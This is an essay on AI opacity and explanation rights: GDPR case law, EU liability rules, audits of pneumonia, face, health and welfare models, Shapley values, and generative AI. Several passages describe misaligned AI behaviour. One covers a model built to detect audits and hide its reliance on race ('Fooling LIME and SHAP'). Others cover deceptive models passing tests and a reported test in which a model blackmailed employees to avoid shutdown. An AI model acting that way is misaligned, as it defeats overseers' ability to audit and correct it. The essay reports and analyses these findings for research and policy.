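The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Buiten complained that the GDPR did not specify what transparency would require in different contexts. Some scholars argued that it contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions, a question the Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled.

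The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. This left a possible gap when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the judgment did not determine how much the agency has to explain.

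In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it led to its result. The main purpose is to let them contest the decision, so the company must explain, in terms they can understand, which personal data it used and how. If the customer's actual credit profile differed from the favourable score Dun & Bradstreet sent her, the company must also explain the difference.

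The Court also held that the complexity of a system does not release a company from this duty. Buiten had accepted that transparency would sometimes not be feasible. For these decisions, a company must now find a way to explain its system or risk breaking EU law by using it.

This may be less demanding in practice than it sounds. The Court was willing to accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. That is close to what Buiten called outcome transparency, which she considered more feasible than explaining the decision model.

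Such an explanation can be accurate and still incomplete. Suppose a bank approves a loan when

0.5 × income − debt ≥ 5

with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 12 gets 3 and is turned down. An extra €4,000 of income would have led to approval, but so would €2,000 less debt. If the bank mentions only income, the applicant may miss the easier remedy. With hundreds of variables instead of two, there are many more such changes, and the company has to decide which ones to report.

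Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment within two weeks. In May 2025, the Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another credit agency case. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court found that the agency had not specified which information was secret and had not submitted the material for review, despite repeated requests.

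Scores rating the complainant's credit as very good came to light only during the proceedings. Nearly six and a half years after the complaint, the court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. An explanation that late is of little use to someone who wanted credit at the time.

### When the company lacks the evidence

A company may be willing to explain a decision but unable to. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions. Different organisations often control different parts of that chain, and the one legally required to explain the decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

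Companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service but not the model version, the instructions the model received or the threshold that turned a score into a refusal. Suppliers also update their models. If a lender rejects an applicant in spring who complains in autumn, rerunning the application may give a different answer, and nobody may be able to tell whether the supplier has changed the model.

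This undermines the kind of explanation the Court suggested. To say how a higher income would have changed the result, the lender needs the version of the system that made the decision, with the same settings. A right to an explanation therefore depends on records that someone must decide to keep before any dispute. Buiten raised a version of this problem when she wrote that the factors covered by a transparency requirement must be clear from the outset.

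### Evidence in liability cases

The EU has made it easier for injured people to bring a claim without understanding the system. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

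A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are at least likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

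The patient with the missed skin cancer could therefore win without showing exactly how the network reached its answer. Like the lighter burden of proof that Buiten suggested for discrimination cases, the directive keeps opacity from automatically defeating a claim. But it does not fully solve the problem of missing records, because a court can only order a manufacturer to disclose evidence it has.

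The European Parliament and Council also kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through software updates, the defence also takes later knowledge into account. But a person injured by a defect that was still undiscoverable can be left without compensation under the directive.

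The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover a refused loan or discrimination in hiring unless the case also involves one of these kinds of damage. Nor does it cover money lost by an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear such losses themselves.

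A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues note in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (2026) that the EU has no general liability regime specific to AI. Stanciuc describes in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

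People with claims outside the directive must rely on national liability law, discrimination law and the GDPR, which may also change. In October 2026, the member states agreed on a position for negotiating amendments to it (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The European Trade Union Institute concludes in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights (as described in Turki 2026, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*). Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work.

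## What examining prediction systems revealed, 2015 to 2025

Buiten based her argument on a few failures that other people had reported. Between 2015 and 2025, researchers and journalists examined several prediction systems closely enough to trace particular harms to particular causes. Some of these examiners could only send pictures to a company's online service, while others had the complete model file. Companies and cities have since changed or dropped several of the systems, but the work still shows how well an examination can identify the concrete risk behind a general worry about AI.

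### Asthma in the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because of something they had noticed in a different model.

That model produced readable rules, and one was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that kept them alive.

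The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to treat asthma as protective, and they knew ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma factor. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that they were still concerned because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective too. The project chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let the researchers see and correct the weight on asthma.

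Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. This method learns a separate curve for each factor, adds a limited number of terms for pairs of factors, and sums the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

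Log-odds are another way to write a probability. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and adding one point raises the risk to about 23%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. Because the model only adds terms together, a doctor can look at the graph for fever and see exactly how much it contributes to the score. The model has 56 terms, few enough to read through.

The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues could repair it by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the score. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate showed that the records contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently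 because staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Reading the model doesn't reveal the correct value for the asthma term, though. If a doctor deletes the term, the model's predictions no longer account for asthma, even though patients with asthma who stay at home are at much higher risk. The records contain little evidence of how much higher, because patients with asthma usually received intensive care, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge it.

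Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana pointed out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, and patients with asthma survive more often under that care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the same prediction to decide who gets that care.

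### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The 1990s researchers gave up some accuracy for readability. On one of their datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

By 2015, improved readable models were nearly as accurate as opaque ones on the tasks that Caruana and colleagues tested. In the second task, the models used almost 4,000 factors to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

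| Model | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost are hard to follow because they combine many small decision models. Caruana and colleagues didn't retrain a neural network for this comparison. On the pneumonia data, the earlier network had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, and the new readable model outperformed logistic regression by 0.014.

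The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objected to the common practice of training an opaque model and then using a second method to explain it. Such an explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, the developer could discard the model and use the explanation alone. An explanation that matches the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about one in ten, and nobody can easily tell which ones.

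Rudin also called it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. When data are in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, many different models often predict about equally well, and there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Her example is a short list of rules that predicted new arrests in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial US tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predicted no arrest for everyone else.

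Rudin proposed that no one should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Bathaee had feared that a legal minimum of transparency could ban better systems. Rudin's rule would avoid this, because it applies only where the black box is no better.

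The argument is much weaker for photographs, sound and free text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a list of rules about pixels would not be readable. Neural networks also perform far better on such data than simple models do. Rudin was working on networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but these still rely on features learned from data. Readable models can also take more skill to build, and a company that charges for a secret formula has little reason to look for a simple one.

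People may not use a readable model well either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which volunteers estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information distracted them. The doctors in the pneumonia case were checking the model itself, which is a different task from using it for one decision after another.

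### Dividing a prediction among its causes

Many organisations already use models that nobody can read and need some way to explain the results. One widely used approach divides the credit for a prediction among the factors that went into it. It is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee turned this rule into a general tool called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

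Suppose a bank's model, given no information about borrowers, predicts that 10% will default. For one applicant, it predicts a 14% chance of default given only their income, 20% given only their postcode and 30% given both. How much of the 20-point increase comes from each factor?

The answer depends on which factor comes first. If the model learns the income first, income adds 4 points (from 10 to 14) and postcode then adds 16 (from 14 to 30). If it learns the postcode first, postcode adds 10 and income then adds 10. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

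- Income: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points
- Postcode: (16 + 10) / 2 = 13 points

The two values add up to 20, so they account for the whole increase. For n factors, the general formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φ<sub>i</sub> is the credit for factor i. S is a set of other factors, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the model's prediction given only those factors. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when factor i is added to S. The sum covers every set that leaves out i, including the empty one.

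The number of sets doubles with each new factor. A model with 15 factors has 32,768 sets, and one with 315 factors has about 10<sup>95</sup>. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, although faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model.

Shapley values have a more basic difficulty, because most models cannot run with a factor missing. To calculate a prediction from income alone, the software has to fill in a postcode, typically by trying the postcodes of many other applicants and averaging the results. Some of these combinations of income and postcode may rarely occur in real life. A different way of filling the gap can produce different Shapley values for the same model and applicant.

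An analyst could also assign credit in other reasonable ways, such as adding each factor to the baseline by itself or removing each factor from the full prediction.

| Method | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each factor alone | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Remove each factor from the full prediction | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Shapley values | 7 | 13 | 20 |

All three methods use the same four predictions and correct arithmetic, but they measure slightly different things. The bank would tell the applicant that income was worth 4, 7 or 10 points, depending on which method it chose.

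*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most in a prediction. The data scientists interviewed for the paper had no agreed way to resolve these conflicts and relied on rules of thumb, such as picking the method they knew best.

A dishonest developer can also manipulate the result. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that could usually distinguish the two. It used race to decide real cases and a harmless factor to decide those it classed as artificial. The explanation tools could then report the harmless factor as the basis of its decisions. An auditor who relies on such a tool needs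 some assurance that the model behaves the same way during the audit as in actual use.

Even a faithful Shapley value doesn't show whether a decision was fair. The 13 points for postcode show that the bank's model relied on postcode, but not whether postcode was a proxy for ethnicity. To find that out, the bank would need to compare the model's predictions with what borrowers from different groups actually did.

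### Face classifiers tested from outside

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined three commercial services that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these services online without disclosing their training data. The researchers had only black-box access.

About 80% of the people in one existing collection of faces and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a classifier could score well on either while doing badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled a test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the six types into lighter and darker.

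| Error rate in 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall figures greatly understated the problem, and figures broken down by only skin type or only sex would have understated it too, because Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men.

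To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments had caused the difference, the researchers looked only at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included many people of both skin types. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

The study showed who was at risk and how often the classifiers failed, but not why. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might have contained too few faces with certain shapes or styles of presentation more common among darker-skinned women, but they could not check this without seeing the data.

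The companies could fix the problem without a public explanation of its cause. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three had released new versions, which took them less than seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests the publicity mattered, although five companies are too few to prove it. The second audit used the same portraits, so some of the improvement may have come from tuning the systems to a test the companies knew.

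Whether anyone should sell the product remained an open question even after its accuracy improved. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed sex from a face.

### A health programme that predicted the wrong thing

Many US health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Through a large hospital, they obtained its risk scores, the insurance data behind them and the patients' later health records. They also knew what quantity the algorithm predicted, which outside researchers rarely learn.

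"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function at the same score.

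The algorithm did not use race as an input. The fault was that it predicted how much money the health system would spend on people, when the programme was supposed to find those who needed care. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care and lower trust between patients and doctors as likely reasons.

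An invented example shows why better predictions would not have helped. Two patients are equally ill, with four chronic conditions each. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The other has trouble getting time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,000. The programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. Even if the model predicts both costs perfectly, the programme will enrol only the first patient.

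Lowering the cut-off to $6,500 would bring in the second patient, but also many healthier people who have good access to care. If the model predicted the number of chronic conditions instead, the two patients would get the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

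Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped that the manufacturer would include the improvement in a later version.

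Shapley values or a full reading of the model could have shown that the algorithm relied on past spending, but they would not necessarily have exposed this fault, because past spending is a sensible way to predict future spending. Seeing the harm required knowing what the programme was for and comparing the scores with the patients' health.

### Rotterdam's list of suspects

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud or errors. Officials ranked everyone by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some investigators reportedly visited people's homes and counted toothbrushes.

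*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the system for an investigation it published in 2023. The city handed over the source code and the finished model after almost two years of requests. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the code of a web page. The journalists therefore had more access than almost any previous outside examiner.

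The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Nobody could follow so many trees by reading them, so the journalists ran two copies of the dataset through the model that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Any difference in the scores then came from that characteristic.

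People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as the same people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. But giving everyone one child and changing nothing else produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other aspects of parents' lives. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

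The training data also had too few young people, with only 52 under 27 where a representative sample would have contained about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other factor, and younger people received higher scores, so the harsh scores for young people rested on little evidence.

In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking names at random. That weakens the main argument for tolerating its unequal effects.

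The journalists could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about one group than another, because they did not know which people in the data had committed fraud. Some groups might have broken the rules more often, or investigators might have looked at them more closely in the past.

Rotterdam paused the system in mid-2021, before the journalists reported their findings in 2023, so some later accounts are wrong to suggest that the findings caused the pause. Before the pause, government-backed auditors had warned that the system's data could produce biased results, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed the model's variables four times and could not remove the bias.

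In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have identified the biases before running the model by examining the categories it used and their history in Dutch welfare policy. A list of inputs that includes language skills is good reason for concern, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or that parenthood itself mattered less than it first appeared to.

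### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2019, the city began developing Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine, the same general kind of additive model as the 2015 pneumonia model. It used 15 factors, excluding sex, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using the model on real applications.

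Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results. The city shared its code, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly.

The first version flagged many more people with a foreign background, but whether it was biased against them depended on the measure.

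| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake.

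Generally, no adjustment can make all these measures equal when the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigation. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 10 applications need investigation in the first group and 30 in the second. The model correctly flags 80% of these, 8 in the first group and 24 in the second, and wrongly flags 10 people in each group. In both groups, 10% of applicants are wrongly flagged. But 10 of the 18 flags in the first group are wrong (56%), compared with 10 of 34 in the second (29%).

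Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would affect every group equally. It retrained the model after giving some past cases more weight and others less. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking whom to investigate. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

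Lighthouse Reports traced the excess investigations to the training data. More than half of the cases in it had needed investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the city had set the cut-off too low. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias reversed, even though anyone could read the model's formula and its 15 factors. Chance may have played some part, because the pilot was fairly small once divided into groups.

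The city found that its caseworkers were also biased and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. When it ended the pilot, it went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, raises this objection in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025), a commentary on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise argues for comparing the good and bad outcomes of such a system with those of the existing procedure. That is a sensible test, but Smart Check didn't clearly pass it, since it led to more investigations without selecting cases better.

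A council of welfare recipients and their advocates disputed whether the city should profile applicants at all, so measuring the bias more precisely could not resolve their objection. The council told the city in 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Which faults required a look inside

| System | What exposed the fault | Did the examiners need to read the model? |
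|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | The asthma term, and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma | Yes, since nobody had thought to test for it |
| Face classifiers | Answers for a balanced set of labelled faces | No |
| Health programme | The target, the scores and later health records | No |
| Rotterdam | Scores for altered records, and the training data | No, but they had to be able to run it |
| Amsterdam | Investigators' findings, counted by group | No |

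In Buiten's scheme of data, testing and decision model, most of these faults began with the data or with what developers chose to have the model predict. This supports her claim that people can study an algorithm's typical faults without fully understanding how it works. Even the Rotterdam journalists, who had the whole model, learned most from changing its inputs and seeing how its outputs changed.

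These examinations depended on information that companies and governments rarely share. Obermeyer and colleagues needed health records and the algorithm's target, which Casper and colleagues would count as outside-the-box access. Only the face classifiers' faults were found without special access, and that study left the cause uncertain. A law that gave auditors the model's weights but no outcome data would have been little use in the health programme or in Amsterdam.

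The pneumonia case shows that outside tests can miss rules nobody suspects, which were the ones that worried the researchers in the 1990s. A doctor who already suspected the asthma rule could have found it in a neural network by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few hundred records and comparing the predictions. Reading all 56 terms of the later model turned up two more doubtful ones, for lung disease and chest pain. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting returns to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, and they explained its predictions for three patients rather than trying to go through it in full.

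## Generative models reopen the question of control, 2023 to 2025

The pneumonia, face and welfare models each had one task, so the people who examined them could judge each model against that task. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. People use the same model for many tasks, such as writing code, summarising contracts and asking about a rash.

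### A product without a specification

In arguing against inscrutability, Kroll assumed that each system has a specific purpose. In ordinary software engineering, developers write down what a program must do and test it against that specification. The developer of a language model can measure how well it predicts text or answers exam questions, but nobody can write down the right response to everything people might type.

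Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a further difficulty in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. If someone asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's employees, it could be for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, and the wording may be identical. The harm in phishing comes from the rest of the attacker's plan, which the model never receives, so no rule about the model's outputs could distinguish the two emails.

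Kroll's reply still holds for a particular use. A bank that uses a language model to answer questions about mortgages can list what the model must never do, such as promise a loan. The bank can test the model on past customers' questions and withdraw it if it fails. The developer remains answerable for its decision to release the model. But the developer can't check that the model is fit for purposes the developer doesn't know about, and the bank, which knows the purpose, often has only black-box access.

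Developers set the training procedure for a language model but, as with earlier neural networks, don't design the mechanisms that result. This matters more for language models because they produce a much wider range of behaviour, most of which no one tested for.

### Amodei's case against opacity

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of generative AI result from its opacity. He repeated a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers set the conditions for training but do not determine the exact structure that results.

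Amodei's first concern is misalignment, in which a system takes harmful actions that its creators did not intend. Training rewards good outputs but doesn't specify how the model produces them, so it could create a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers who can't see how a model works internally can't predict when such a tendency will appear, so they struggle to rule it out. They can test the model's behaviour, but a deceptive model may behave well during the test. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

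Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model always passes their test, and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. A pass then lowers their estimate only to about 9%. If examining the model's internals could catch nine out of ten deceptive models, a clean result would instead lower the estimate to about 1%.

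The concern about misuse is that a model may know dangerous things, such as facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers can add filters and train the model to refuse, but a huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and developers can find one only by trying it. Amodei suggests that developers who could see inside the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge it has.

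That is plausible for dangerous knowledge but much less so for phishing. Even a perfect reading of the model would show only that it was writing a persuasive email, because the criminal plan isn't in the model. Such a reading also wouldn't protect models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

Opacity also makes it hard to judge how serious the danger is. Amodei knew of experiments in which models lied after somewhat artificial training, but of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use. He writes that some people find the theoretical arguments for such behaviour compelling, others find them laughable, and he can sympathise with both. Nobody can catch a model "red-handed" without seeing what happens inside it. This is a good reason to research models' inner workings, but it is not evidence of danger, because solid evidence would also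 be missing if the models were harmless.

A month later, Anthropic reported that a new model sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in tests when told that it was going to be shut down. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), company executives said the behaviour justified further study but insisted that the model was safe after their fixes. The testers found this by watching what the model did, so behavioural tests can expose at least some deception. Because the testers had staged the situation, the results don't show how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use.

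Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* gives a less mysterious explanation of such results. It argues that a model given a dramatic scenario and told to "act boldly" produces text that suits the scenario. This may be the general cause, but knowing it would not let a bank predict which of its customers' messages will have a similar effect.

### The argument from powerful black boxes

Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A research group called AI Impacts had already built an argument on a similar claim. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out four premises for the view that AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future:

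1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms.
2. Developers create AI systems by repeatedly modifying random systems towards the behaviour they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms that result.
3. Systems whose mechanisms nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences than well-understood ones.
4. If such systems are powerful, the undesired consequences may be catastrophic.

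The first premise is the easiest to attack. Grace and colleagues themselves point out that drug development appears to involve trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms, much as Scherer had said of antidepressants. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that people have long used and improved biological products without fully understanding them. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes that physicists likewise relied on Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to estimate a result, even when the simulations were inscrutable in practice.

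Medicines are a weaker precedent for general-purpose AI than they first appear. Drug trials help predict a drug's later effects because later patients resemble those in the trial and the drug's chemistry stays the same. But people can put a language model to a new use overnight, and it may behave differently when the input looks like a test. The history of medicine supports using products nobody understands when their tests resemble their later use.

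The second premise fairly describes how developers train neural networks. The third has mixed support from the prediction systems of the previous decade. Being able to read a model helped the pneumonia researchers find the asthma rule, but it didn't prevent the failure of Amsterdam's welfare model.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the danger is large. A poorly understood technology could be ten times as risky as a well-understood one and still pose a negligible risk to humanity as a whole. Grace and colleagues list this objection too. The argument also needs an account of how an AI system would become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and why nobody would stop it.

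### Would opening the box make AI predictable?

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that neural networks will ever be fully explainable. Ball wrote *On AI "Black Boxes"* in response to US senators who wanted explainable AI. The essay probably predates Amodei's, since Ball treats work from August 2024 as new.

Ball describes neural networks as emergent orders, organised systems that, like markets and brains, arise without a central designer. Training keeps whatever works, so the result may have no tidy explanation. Ball relies on the work of the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who compares this in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around. Wolfram says the wall's pattern reflects the available stones and has no overarching theory behind it.

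Ball's argument about prediction uses Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. To add up all the whole numbers from 1 to n, a person can do the additions one by one or use the formula

n × (n + 1) / 2

The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the sum of the first million whole numbers, 500,000,500,000, without almost a million additions. A computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut. Someone who knows its rules perfectly must still run it to learn the result. If neural networks are like this, even complete knowledge of the weights would not let anyone predict a model's behaviour without running the model.

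A developer could still test a copy of the model on a single message, but a bank can't test every possible message to learn whether one would make its assistant reveal another customer's data.

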